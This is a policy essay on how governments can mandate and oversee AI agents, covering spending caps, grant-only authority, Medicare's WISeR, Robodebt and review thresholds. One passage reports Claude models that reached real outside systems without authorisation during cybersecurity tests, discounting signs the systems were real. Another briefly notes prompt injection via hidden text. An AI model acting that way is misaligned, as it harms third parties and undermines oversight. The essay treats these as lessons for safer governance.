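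IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), official guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, separates an agent's "action-space", which is everything its tools and permissions allow it to do, from its autonomy, which is how freely it can decide how to reach a goal. The governor has to set both. For the action-space, the guidance recommends "least privilege", or giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires. The benefits agent needs to open the claimant's tax record, but not to search the whole tax database. As a rule of thumb, nobody should be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

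A list of forbidden actions is still useful because one tool can serve many purposes. An agent that may write to claimants can use the same tool to ask for a missing payslip or to demand repayment of a debt. The list rules out the second use. It should also bar the agent from changing its own instructions or lending its access to another agent.

Limits on money should cap the daily total as well as each payment. Suppose the benefits system makes 500 payments an hour of about 600 euros each, with a limit of 2,000 euros per payment. If a fault doubles every payment to about 1,200 euros, none of them breaks the limit. A daily cap of 3 million euros would stop the faulty system after five hours but would not interrupt normal payments, which total about 2.4 million euros over an eight-hour day. FINOS, a foundation that develops open-source software and standards for finance, recommends money thresholds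 of this kind, along with restrictions on what agents can do outside working hours. It also advises keeping a dated version of every set of permissions, so that an investigator can check what an agent was allowed to do on a given day. Limits on data should cover memory too, because an agent that stores personal details between sessions can leak them later.

The mandate then lists what the system must refer to a person. IMDA suggests requiring approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for unusual behaviour. In one of its case studies, Dayos, a Singapore automation company, scored each type of internal IT request before choosing any thresholds. It considered how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles the easiest 60% of requests, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a cross-section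 of these. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. A government would find fewer cases for the first group, because its mistakes can be harder to reverse than a bad password reset, as when someone is evicted because a benefit payment came late.

An expiry date ends a system's authority unless somebody renews it, so that authority doesn't continue merely because nobody is paying attention. But the date does little to limit the system if the agency can't manage without it. If there are no staff to take over 100,000 claims, the official responsible for renewal has little choice but to approve it.

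Finally, a named official signs. IMDA makes senior leaders responsible for defining the uses they permit and the data that agents may access, and leaves design and testing to product teams. In government, the official who signs also needs to confirm that the law allows the agency to do what the system will do.

### A mandate for the benefits agency

A short mandate for the hypothetical agency might read as follows.

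1. Objective: pay every claimant the amount the law provides, within five working days. Each month the agency re-examines a random sample of decisions and publishes wrongful refusals and wrongful payments separately. Money saved does not count as success.
2. Permitted actions: the system may read the claim and the claimant's own tax and residence records, ask the claimant's employer to confirm wages, write to the claimant for missing documents, and grant the full amount claimed.
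3. Forbidden actions: the system may not refuse, reduce, suspend or reclaim a benefit. It may not change its own instructions or give its access to another system.
4. Limits: the system may pay up to 2,000 euros on one claim and 3 million euros in one day. It may open records only for claims assigned to it, and may not keep personal data for use in other claims.
5. Referral: the system must send a caseworker every claim that it would not grant in full, every claim that involves part-time earnings, and every claim where the claimant asks for a person.
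6. Expiry: this mandate ends after 12 months, or as soon as the supplier changes the AI model, unless the signing official renews it.
7. Signature: the head of benefits decisions signs by name, after the agency's lawyers have advised in writing that the system's rules follow the statute.

The clause on part-time earnings is temporary. The head of benefits decisions can remove it by issuing a new version once staff have tested the corrected instruction.

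### Authority to grant but not to refuse

The third clause allows the system to grant a claim but not to refuse one. The case for this limit is that wrongly refusing a claim does far more harm than wrongly paying one. A wrongful refusal deprives one household of 600 euros it may need for rent, whereas all taxpayers share the 600-euro cost of a wrongful payment.

Suppose that, without review, the system would grant 80,000 of the month's claims and refuse 20,000, with 1,000 errors in each group. Reviewing only the refusals would take about 3,300 hours, or 28 reviewers instead of 139, and cost 120,000 euros. One refusal in 20 would be wrong, so a reviewer would come across an error about every three hours instead of every eight. If staff caught all 1,000 errors, the agency would spend 120 euros for each wrongful refusal prevented.

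The agency would still make 1,000 wrongful payments a month, worth 600,000 euros if none of that money was due. Reviewing the other 80,000 claims would cost 480,000 euros, so it would pay for itself only if staff caught more than 80% of the 1,000 errors. Leaving the grants unreviewed is therefore defensible on cost alone. That case would be weaker if people learned which false claims the system accepts. A wrongful payment can also hurt the person who receives it if the agency asks for the money back after they have spent it in good faith.

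One-sided authority also requires refusal to be defined broadly. A system that can't refuse a claim but can pay half of it, or suspend it, has much the same power as one that can refuse. Delay is harder to rule out. If the 28 reviewers fall behind, claimants wait without money and may have no decision to appeal. A manager with too few reviewers can also shorten the queue by having the system grant more doubtful claims.

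Granting an application is not always the safer choice. A wrongly issued firearms licence endangers people other than the applicant, so a government might want a person to sign every licence it issues. In medicine, wrongly approving treatment and wrongly refusing it can both hurt the same patient.

### Medicare's WISeR model

The US government is testing a version of one-sided authority in Medicare, its health insurance programme for older and disabled people. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, six private companies use AI and clinicians to review requests for certain treatments, such as steroid injections in the spine and implanted nerve stimulators. The review usually takes place before treatment, a process called prior authorisation. A doctor can skip this step, but then the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. The model began in six states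 on 1 January 2026 and runs until the end of 2031.

The *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, gives the aim as "auto-approvals" wherever possible. A human clinician with relevant expertise must review any "non-affirmation", or refusal of advance approval. This clinician works for the participating company, not the government. Before a refusal goes out, CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) requires the clinician to conduct a medical review and confirm that the request doesn't meet Medicare's criteria.

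This protection does not cover some refusals made under ordinary administrative rules. A company can dismiss a request with a missing or invalid Medicare number without anyone reviewing whether the patient needs the treatment. If a doctor has skipped prior authorisation and doesn't send the medical records within 45 days, Medicare's claims contractor denies the payment, also without a clinician considering the case.

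The larger problem is the objective. CMS pays WISeR's companies a percentage of the savings from their reviews, so they earn money only when Medicare doesn't pay for a treatment, whether or not the patient needed it. *The Agentic State* similarly urges governments to pay for agents by the transaction or by the outcome, which can work if governments choose the right outcome.

CMS has tried to correct for this by auditing decisions and cutting the pay of companies that make inaccurate ones. The companies must also process unlimited resubmissions at their own expense, and they lose their payment if a refusal is overturned on appeal. These measures are deterrents, but the last one depends on patients and doctors appealing. If one wrongly refused patient in ten appealed and won, the company would keep its payment for the other nine unless an audit caught the mistakes.

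Most of the documented trouble so far concerns delay. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS confronted four of the six companies between January and March, as shown by agency letters that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. The New Jersey company had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, when the limit for a first decision was three. CMS learned that the Arizona company had sent no decision letters. In its letter to the Washington company, CMS mentioned "denial patterns that raise questions". The New Jersey and Arizona companies largely blamed a rushed start for their problems. Sixteen hospitals in Washington told their trade association that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two.

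Cohen's *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Electronic Frontier Foundation, 2026) finds reports of patient harm in the first thousand pages of records. Hanson is more cautious about the later letters, which don't establish that anyone lost medically necessary care. Either way, a rule about who reviews refusals can't help patients who are still waiting for a decision.

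WISeR has reduced treatment. Levin-Scherz (2026), *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett in the medical journal *JAMA* that compared the six states with others over the programme's first six months. Use of the spinal injections fell by about 15% and use of other targeted services by about 20%, while use of untargeted services showed no significant change. That is good evidence that the programme caused the fall. But a count of procedures doesn't show how many patients avoided a useless operation and how many gave up on a useful one. A governor would need to review a sample of refused requests to find out.

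WISeR also shows that a mandate may need its own legal authority. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the notice launching WISeR was a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress. It found that the notice "substantially affects the rights and obligations" of doctors and patients (decision reproduced by congress.wiki, 2026). In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the model.

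### Limits in words and limits in software

A governor can instruct an AI agent not to refuse claims, or remove its ability to refuse them. IMDA recommends removing the ability wherever possible. An agent may misread an instruction or lose track of it, and someone else may get the agent to ignore it by hiding text in a document the agent reads. Even then, the agent can't refuse a claim if the payment system accepts refusals only from caseworkers' accounts.

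Software can enforce only part of what a mandate means, however.

| Term in the mandate | How software can enforce it | What people still have to check |
|---|---|---|
| The system never refuses a claim | The case system accepts refusals only from a caseworker's account | Whether the caseworker considered the evidence |
| 2,000 euros a claim, 3 million a day | The payment system blocks anything above either limit | Whether a 600-euro payment is correct |
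| Only records for assigned claims | The database asks for a matching claim number | Whether the agent understood the record |
| Part-time earnings go to a caseworker | The case system checks the income field | Whether earnings appear only in an attached letter |

A written limit also fails if the people who wrote it are wrong about the system's surroundings. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions told each model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left internet access open. The instructions didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise.

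Besides the configuration error, Anthropic faulted the models for reasoning in a biased way, discounting evidence that their surroundings were real, and for acting recklessly to complete their tasks. But it believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. One model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because the model could reach it. When researchers reran parts of that test with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. Clear written limits can therefore help, though another model carried on despite most attempts to make it clearer that its surroundings were real.

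These tests asked models to break into a system, and Anthropic ran them without the safeguards on its released products, so they don't show how often a benefits agent would exceed its mandate. But an agency could easily make a similar configuration error, such as telling an agent that it is working on a test copy of the payment system while its account still has access to the live one. A separate IMDA case study recommends trying forbidden actions before deployment to see whether the restrictions hold. For the benefits agency, that would mean using the agent's account to submit a refusal, a 2,001-euro payment and a search for a stranger's tax record, and confirming that all three fail.

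### What governments have delegated so far

Almost every developed country uses AI in government, but few of the published examples involve agents with authority over citizens. The OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* reports that 35 of the 36 member countries surveyed use AI in at least one area of government. The survey excludes Germany and the United States, and most of its data cover 2023 and 2024, before governments had much opportunity to use agents. The working systems described in the report mainly supply information or drafts. Iceland's chatbot, Askur, handles 90% of correspondence from citizens on the government's central portal. In 2023, Brazil's Alice system analysed nearly 191,000 public purchases for signs of fraud or error and triggered 203 audits.

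The same survey suggests that many governments lack parts of a mandate even for these simpler systems. Only 14 of the 36 countries require a risk assessment before deployment, and 11 audit systems afterwards. Half say they use evidence of potential efficiency or savings when deciding whether to adopt AI, but only 10 report measuring any impact.

Plans for agents go much further. In the World Economic Forum article *Where should governments start with agentic AI?*, Ommundsen imagines someone applying for housing benefit on a Sunday evening and getting approval by Monday morning without any official logging in. That would fit one-sided authority, since the system grants the claim. The article's readiness framework, produced with the consultancy Capgemini and the Global Government Technology Centre in Berlin, rates 70 government functions by potential value and by how difficult it would be to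 use agents responsibly. Half of them rate as high or medium readiness, with appointments and document checks among the best candidates.

These ratings help a government decide where to start, but they don't measure how well agents perform the work. Ommundsen also cites a Capgemini survey in which 90% of 350 public-sector organisations planned to explore or deploy agents within two or three years. However, "explore" is vague, and Capgemini sells advice on exploring and deploying agents. *The Agentic State* stated in May 2025 that no playbook existed and that even the most digitally advanced administrations were only starting to experiment. In September 2026 the officials in the OECD working group still thought that agents' capabilities were developing faster than the arrangements for governing them.

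Singapore has produced the most practical official guidance of these. Its government launched the framework in January 2026 and expanded it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Many of the framework's detailed examples come from business, and some restrict agents quite tightly. At Bank of Singapore, agents read tax and property documents and draft a report on where a customer's wealth came from, but staff must validate the report and the agents may not accept or reject the customer. The framework also warns that some risk always remains and that an organisation has to decide whether it can accept that risk.

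### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the mandate itself was wrong. From 2015 to 2019 the government used an automated system to find people it had supposedly overpaid in benefits and demand the money back. The system was a simple program, not an AI agent, and it applied its rule as designed.

Australian claimants reported their income every two weeks, but the tax office held annual figures. Under the income-averaging rule, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year and compared the result with what people had reported. Someone might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose their job and correctly report no income for the 13 fortnights they spend on benefits. Their annual income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight, so the system would treat them as having failed to report A$500 in each of those 13 fortnights. If benefits fell by 50 cents for each dollar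 earned, it would calculate a debt of A$3,250, although the person owed nothing.

When the comparison suggested an overpayment, the system issued a debt notice without human oversight, according to The Daily Aus' *Govt makes $475 million settlement for Robodebt victims*. Notices wrongly demanded more than A$1.7 billion in total. The government recovered over A$750 million of this from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023). The number of people affected depends on the definition used. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, refers to more than 500,000 victims.

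The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". According to RNZ (2025), it found that the scheme had pushed vulnerable people further into debt and caused multiple suicides. The inquiry also heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was lawful. Robodebt was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the commission recounts that the government didn't stop raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful that year.

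In 2020 the government settled a class action, agreeing to repay A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. It also cancelled the remaining debts based on averaging. The claimants' law firm appealed after the Royal Commission found new evidence of wrongdoing, and in September 2025 the government agreed to a second settlement of A$548.5 million. SBS reports that A$475 million of this was compensation for victims. RNZ puts total repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion. The government had promoted the scheme as a way to recover A$1.7 billion, according to The Independent.

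Several parts of a good mandate could have limited the damage. An objective based on correct debts, rather than money recovered, would have required someone to check whether people owed the amounts in the notices. One-sided authority would have stopped the system from sending demands by itself. A mandate that expired after 12 months would have forced officials to decide whether to renew it around the time of the public criticism in 2016.

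None of these would have been enough if the officials in charge still accepted averaging. A caseworker told to treat an averaged figure as proof of income would have approved the same false debt, and the system would have passed a permission check because it was doing what it was allowed to do. Caseworkers could have caught the error by asking for payslips, but only if their instructions let payslips outweigh the average. The most direct protection would have been to get independent legal advice before anyone signed, and to bar the system from raising debts until the lawyers had confirmed that the rule was lawful.

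## Deciding which cases go to a person

The benefits agency's mandate sends some claims, such as proposed refusals, to a caseworker. Each referral takes staff time and delays a decision, so the governor needs a way to judge which referrals are worth making.

### When a review is worth its cost

Take a single claim that nobody has checked. Let *p* be the chance that the system's decision is wrong and *C* the cost of an error. A reviewer catches a share *d* of errors, which saves *p·d·C* on average. The reviewer also wrongly overturns a share *f* of correct decisions, which adds an average cost of (1 − *p*)·*f·C*. If the review itself costs *R*, it is worth making when

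*p·d·C* − (1 − *p*)·*f·C* > *R*.

Solving for *p* gives the threshold above which the governor should send a claim to a person:

*p* > (*R* + *f·C*) / ((*d* + *f*)·*C*).

At the benefits agency, a review costs 6 euros and an error costs 600. If reviewers catch half of all errors and never overturn a correct decision, a review saves more than it costs when the chance of error is above 6/300, or 2%. If they still catch half of all errors but overturn 1% of correct decisions, the threshold rises to 12/306, or about 3.9%.

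That 1% matters so much because correct decisions greatly outnumber wrong ones. If staff reviewed all 100,000 claims, they would correct 1,000 of the 2,000 errors but introduce 980 new ones among the 98,000 correct decisions. The agency would spend 600,000 euros a month to reduce the number of errors by 20.

Reviewing is much more useful if the system can sort claims by risk. Suppose it can divide them into three groups:

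| Risk group | Claims | Chance of error | Errors | Reviewers needed | Monthly gain or loss from reviewing the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5,000 | 20% | 1,000 | 7 | +246,000 euros |
| Medium | 15,000 | 4% | 600 | 21 | +3,600 euros |
| Low | 80,000 | 0.5% | 400 | 111 | −837,600 euros |

Seven people reviewing the high-risk group produce nearly all of the available gain. Reviewing the medium group adds very little, and a slightly worse *d* or *f* would turn that gain into a loss.

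DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a simpler rule, which is to escalate when the chance of error is above *R/C*. In their model the right answer is whatever the human would have chosen, so the reviewer can't be wrong (*d* = 1 and *f* = 0). The agency's threshold would then be 1%, but with its actual reviewers it would lose money on every claim it sent them whose risk was between 1% and 3.9%.

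### Harms that money doesn't measure

The figure of 600 euros covers only the payment, not the eviction that may follow a wrongful refusal. The governor can allow for this by giving wrongful refusals a higher cost, say 1,800 euros. When a reviewer checks a proposed refusal, an error by the system then costs 1,800 euros, while a reviewer who overturns a correct refusal causes an undue payment of 600 euros. The threshold falls to 1.3%. For a proposed grant, the costs are reversed and the threshold rises to 7.5%.

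This supports the agency's decision to let the system grant claims but not refuse them. In the earlier example, the error rate was 5% for proposed refusals, well above their threshold, and 1.25% for proposed grants, well below theirs.

High stakes alone don't justify a review, however. If the reviewer's mistakes are as harmful as the system's, as they can be in medicine, raising *C* makes the cost of the review negligible, but the threshold never drops below *f*/(*d* + *f*), about 2% here. Below that point, reviewers introduce more errors than they remove.

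Some values don't fit into *C*. People may want an official to hear them out before a refusal, even if the hearing rarely changes the result. A government that thinks people are entitled to this hearing should guarantee it with a fixed rule, since any number it assigned to the hearing would be arbitrary.

### Who gets sent to the queue

The formula also adds up costs across all claimants, regardless of who bears them. Systems' outputs tend to be less certain for people with sparse or unusual records, such as recent immigrants, so a single threshold may send their cases to the queue far more often.

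In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) analyse this problem under UK law, using consumer credit and predictions of reoffending as examples. They criticise systems that withhold uncertain predictions and leave the official to decide unaided. In lending, applicants from under-represented groups then wait longer, and their outcomes depend more on which loan officer they get. Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral-looking uncertainty threshold can be indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the organisation can't justify it as proportionate. The organisation would have to consider less discriminatory options, such as recalibrating the model or setting different thresholds for different groups.

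Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show officials the prediction with a yellow warning flag. They consider this legally safer, but they don't know whether it improves decisions, because a prejudiced official could treat the flag as a reason to refuse. At the benefits agency, a referral might help an immigrant whose foreign payslips the system misread, but the longer wait is more certain than the help. The governor should therefore compare both referral rates and waiting times between groups.

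An agency could also abuse the queue, because making someone wait long enough has much the same effect as refusing them. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns of "strategic abstention", in which an institution uses uncertainty as an excuse to defer decisions on people it would rather not serve.

### Estimating the chance of error

Nobody observes *p* directly, so the usual substitute is a confidence score. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) compares three ways to get one from a language model. The first uses the probability the model assigns to its answer, the second asks the model to state its confidence in words or as a percentage, and the third runs the same question several times and measures how often the answers agree.

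Confidence scores are calibrated if, for example, 90% of the decisions scored at 90% turn out to be right. Calibration isn't enough for choosing cases. If the benefits system gave every claim a confidence of 98%, it would be perfectly calibrated, since 2% of its decisions are wrong, but the governor couldn't tell which claims to send to a person. The scores also have to rank wrong decisions below right ones. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right decision has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

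The reverse can also happen. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving, then attempt them. Its average estimate for the 87 valid problems was 61.7%, but it solved only 9 of them, or 10.3%. It still did better on the problems it rated highest, solving 4 of the 17 it had rated at 75% or more and 5 of the other 70. A governor with seven reviewers could use such a ranking to pick the riskiest 5,000 claims, but couldn't use the raw scores to work out whether 5,000 was the right number.

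Poor calibration is fairly easy to fix if the agency has past decisions with known answers, because it can map each score to the accuracy observed at that score. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that this cut the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 16–27 percentage points to 0.5–3.2. But a gap of 3.2 points is large when the agency's threshold is an error risk of 3.9%. This kind of recalibration also doesn't change how the scores rank cases, so it can't fix scores that don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

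Buying a more accurate model won't necessarily solve the problem. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 deliberately awkward multiple-choice questions, some of them unanswerable without inside knowledge. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Five models scored worse than random guessing with a stated confidence of 25%. The most accurate model did not have the best score.

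All of these methods depend on new cases resembling old ones. Novelty detection is a separate check that measures how far a claim differs from those the agency used to develop and test the system. It might flag the first claims from workers on a new type of contract, for which past accuracy is a poor guide. But it will also flag unusual claims that are easy to decide, and it can miss a claim that looks familiar when the law has changed.

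### Letting the system ask for help

An agent can also decide for itself when to ask for help, but it must then estimate the risk and decide how much risk is acceptable. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested both abilities in eight language models, using records of human decisions such as loan approvals. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. In most tests, the model received a hint about how accurate its prediction was likely to be.

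Models given the same kind of information differed widely in how often they escalated cases. GPT-5-mini escalated half of its cases when its accuracy was about 53%, little better than chance. By extrapolation, Llama 3.3 70B would have escalated more than half even at 100% accuracy. Neither size nor model family predicted the accuracy at which a model would escalate half of its cases. Without the hint, models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated on average, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on some loan decisions and overestimated it by up to 27 points on some content moderation decisions.

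Stating the costs helped, mainly in models that reasoned before answering. When told that an error cost four times as much as an escalation and given more room to reason, GPT-5-mini made the right choice 87% of the time, up from 65%. Further training on worked examples brought a small Qwen model to almost 100%, including on a type of decision it had not seen in training. But when the researchers removed the hint, its score fell to about 84%, because it had learned to apply the rule to an accuracy figure but not to find that figure, so it made figures up.

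Ordinary software can compare a risk estimate with a threshold without any training. The governor should therefore have separate software apply the threshold to a tested estimate of risk, and treat the agent's requests for help as another reason to escalate.

### Selective prediction and learning to defer

Selective prediction is the study of systems that may decline to answer. The idea is older than language models, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejected cases. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) gives the two standard measures. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk is its average loss on those answers, often the error rate. In the benefits example, if staff take the high-risk group, coverage is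 95% and selective risk is 1,000 errors in 95,000 claims, or about 1.05%.

A governor can set the acceptable risk first and then find the threshold. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that tests each threshold on cases with known answers and calculates a cautious upper estimate of the error rate. Among the thresholds whose estimate is within the acceptable risk, it picks the one that lets the system answer the most cases. The guarantee is statistical, applies to the accepted answers as a group, and holds only while new cases resemble the test cases.

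*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much staff time depends on the quality of the confidence scores. The researchers ran 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits, such as checking whether an intensive-care patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Audits with low stated confidence would go to a clinician, whom the researchers assumed to be right 90% of the time. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But for the AI and clinicians together to reach 76% accuracy, clinicians would have to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 and only 29.6% with Sonnet 5. With 100,000 benefit claims a month, the same difference would mean 9,600 more reviews, the work of about 13 people.

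Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence scores were better at separating its errors from its correct answers, though no system did this well (AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.71). Google's Gemini models reported 100% confidence in up to 73% of cases, which leaves a governor no way to choose which of those cases to review. One of these models used only five different scores and could meet the target only if clinicians reviewed everything. A threshold that just meets the target in testing may also fail on new cases. When Chatrath and colleagues chose thresholds without a safety margin, only 46% of the resulting policies passed a test on new cases, compared with 95% when they aimed five points above the target.

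Ranking can be much worse for some groups than for others. Grimbly tested mostly small and medium-sized open models on exam questions in English and 16 African languages. AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. To keep a model's error rate in an African language as low as in English, an agency would have to let it answer only 7.6% of the questions. Larger models may do better, and the results don't show how much of the gap comes from weak confidence scores and how much from questions that are harder for the models. But a government serving several language groups could still have to choose between more errors and a longer queue for minority-language speakers.

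Learning to defer also takes the human reviewer's performance into account. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes it as a generalisation of abstention in which a system learns its predictions and its rule for passing cases to an expert together. In the formula, *d* and *f* then vary from claim to claim. Suppose a claim has a 10% risk of error but depends on a document nobody can verify, so reviewers would catch only a tenth of the errors. With *f* at 1%, reviewing it loses money. A claim with a 3% risk is worth reviewing if staff would catch nine errors in ten. The agency needs data on how its reviewers perform on each type of claim, which is difficult to get.

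### Triggers that don't depend on confidence

Fixed triggers are useful because they still work when the confidence score is wrong. The simplest is the legal category of the decision, which the case system can usually read from the file. *AllotNet* (2026), a proposed model for allocating humanitarian aid, lets the system build a queue for human review but says it "may not reject anyone on its own". It also notes that the EU's AI Act classes systems that evaluate eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk. However, a category trigger sends easy refusals to staff along with hard ones.

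Irreversibility is a reason for caution because it makes errors more harmful. Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* applies this idea to whole projects, assigning each one to one of four impact levels according to factors such as its effects on rights, health and economic interests and how long those effects last. The level determines the safeguards, including how far people must be involved in decisions, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* guidance. Under the same guidance, departments should choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the answer to a question, so ignorance about a risk can lower the score. An agency can sometimes make an action reversible, for example by paying a claim provisionally while a caseworker checks it.

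The claimant's vulnerability matters for the same reason. Losing 600 euros is much worse for someone with no savings than for someone with 20,000 euros. But the agency can take vulnerability into account only if it knows about it, and some people will not want to tell a benefits office that they are ill or about to lose their home.

A claimant's own request for review is especially valuable because it doesn't depend on how confident the system is. Someone who knows what they earned can challenge a decision even if the system gave it 99% confidence. German tax returns include a field where taxpayers can explain why an official should look at their case, and filling it in takes the return out of fully automated processing. Requests will catch few overpayments, though, since the recipient has little reason to complain. Relying on requests also favours people who know they can ask.

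Germany's other main trigger for human review protects the state's revenue. Since 2017, German tax offices have been able to issue fully automated assessments, with a risk management system selecting returns for an official to check. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*, the system aims to prevent tax evasion, and the authorities keep its technical details secret, presumably so that people can't plan around them. Secrecy is sensible for detecting fraud, but it makes it harder for outsiders to find out whether the system unfairly singles out certain groups. A system designed to find lost revenue is also unlikely to flag taxpayers who have paid too much.

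### Tiers and written policies

An escalation scheme can have several levels. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), the system accepts cases above one threshold, rejects those below another and sends the rest to people. The benefits agency's mandate rules out automatic rejection, so it would use only the upper threshold. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) puts a larger model between a small one and the human expert. This did better than a single model on three sets of exam questions, but not on a fourth set of medical questions.

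A review band can also be too small to reduce errors much. *Deterministic Fuzzy Triage for Legal Compliance Classification and Evidence Retrieval* (2026) used such bands to sort legal clauses and decided about 97% of them automatically. The classifier was wrong on only 1–3% of clauses, and sending the hardest 2–4% to people barely changed the overall error rate, though the bands still helped to organise the work.

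For software to apply a scheme, someone has to write it in a form that software can read. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, illustrate this with an email agent whose policy has fields for who must act, what they must do, when and through which channel. One entry requires the person who started the task to approve an email after the agent drafts it. For the benefits agency, a similar policy might look like this:

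| When | What | Who | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system would not grant in full, or the claimant asks for a person | Decide the claim | Caseworker | Main queue, within five working days |
| The claim involves part-time earnings | Check the income calculation | Caseworker | Main queue, within five working days |
| Estimated risk of error is above 3.9% | Review the proposed grant | Caseworker | Main queue, within three working days |
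| The claim is unlike any in the test data | Decide how the rules apply | Benefits-law specialist | Specialist queue, within five working days |
| Nobody has acted by the deadline | Reassign the claim or authorise a provisional payment | Team leader | Immediate alert |

In the email example, a language model judged whether the "when" condition had been met. Cheng and colleagues suggest using fixed rules for clear cases and a model's judgement for ambiguous ones, but their example is an illustration and they did not test it. A model that fails to notice a condition will also fail to escalate the case, so the agency should keep fixed rules for refusals and requests for a person.

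Agents that take several actions on one claim need a policy that covers sequences of actions as well as individual ones. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission forum that promotes an open-source oversight tool, gives the example of an agent allowed to read, export and delete data. Each action may look harmless, but together they can amount to theft. The post recommends that software permit, deny or refer each consequential action and record why. It also warns that "a review queue that flags every event" isn't effective oversight.

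### How escalation fails

The most serious weakness is that confident errors never reach a reviewer. In the benefits example, better reviewers would not find any of the 400 errors in the low-risk group. Misreading the part-time earnings rule could lead the system to make 500 more errors with high confidence, because it would apply the wrong rule consistently. The mandate catches those 500 only because somebody already knows about the problem.

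Experience may not correct this. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) show that systems that learn from their reviewers get feedback only on the cases they refer. If early results make a group of cases look safer than it is, the system stops referring them and gets no feedback that could correct the mistake. The researchers' algorithm initially treats the AI as unreliable at each confidence level and refers cases until reviews show otherwise. It worked well in tests on mathematics and medical questions, but the researchers assumed that human experts were always right. An agency can get some of the same protection by sending reviewers a few randomly chosen cases in which the AI is confident, as German tax law requires for tax returns.

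Referrals can also exceed what the staff can handle. Seven reviewers can handle 5,040 claims a month. If a change in the law raises referrals to 6,000, the backlog grows by 960 a month, and after six months a new referral waits more than a month for a decision. Saketos and colleagues show that the best threshold depends on the backlog, because each new referral delays the ones behind it. If that delay raises the true cost of a review from 6 to 18 euros, the agency's threshold doubles to about 7.8%. This is efficient, but two people with identical claims could get different treatment because one applied in a busy week. A government could reduce that unfairness by varying only the risk threshold and keeping the referral rules for refusals and personal requests fixed.

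Finally, escalation changes the reviewers' work. Chatrath and colleagues note that the cases a stricter rule sends to people may be harder, so the reviewers' success rate can change with the rule. In the high-risk group, the system gets one claim in five wrong, so staff who review only those claims may come to expect errors. If that expectation raised *f* from 1% to 5%, the threshold would rise to about 10.9%, and reviewing the medium-risk group would do more harm than good. Staff may also forget what an ordinary claim looks like and so find it harder to recognise an unusual one.

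The agency could mix 500 ordinary claims a month into the queue without labelling them, at a cost of 3,000 euros. This would give reviewers some practice with ordinary claims. But at an error rate of 0.5%, those claims would contain only two or three errors, too few to show the governor whether the rate had doubled.

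## What human review of government decisions adds, misses and costs

The rule for choosing which claims to review assumed that the benefits agency's staff catch half of the system's errors and wrongly overturn 1% of its correct decisions. Governments rarely measure either rate. The best evidence comes from unemployment insurance, bail and child protection, and it is mixed. Most bail judges in one American city made worse decisions when they overrode an algorithm, while social workers in Colorado used one to make better choices about which families to visit.

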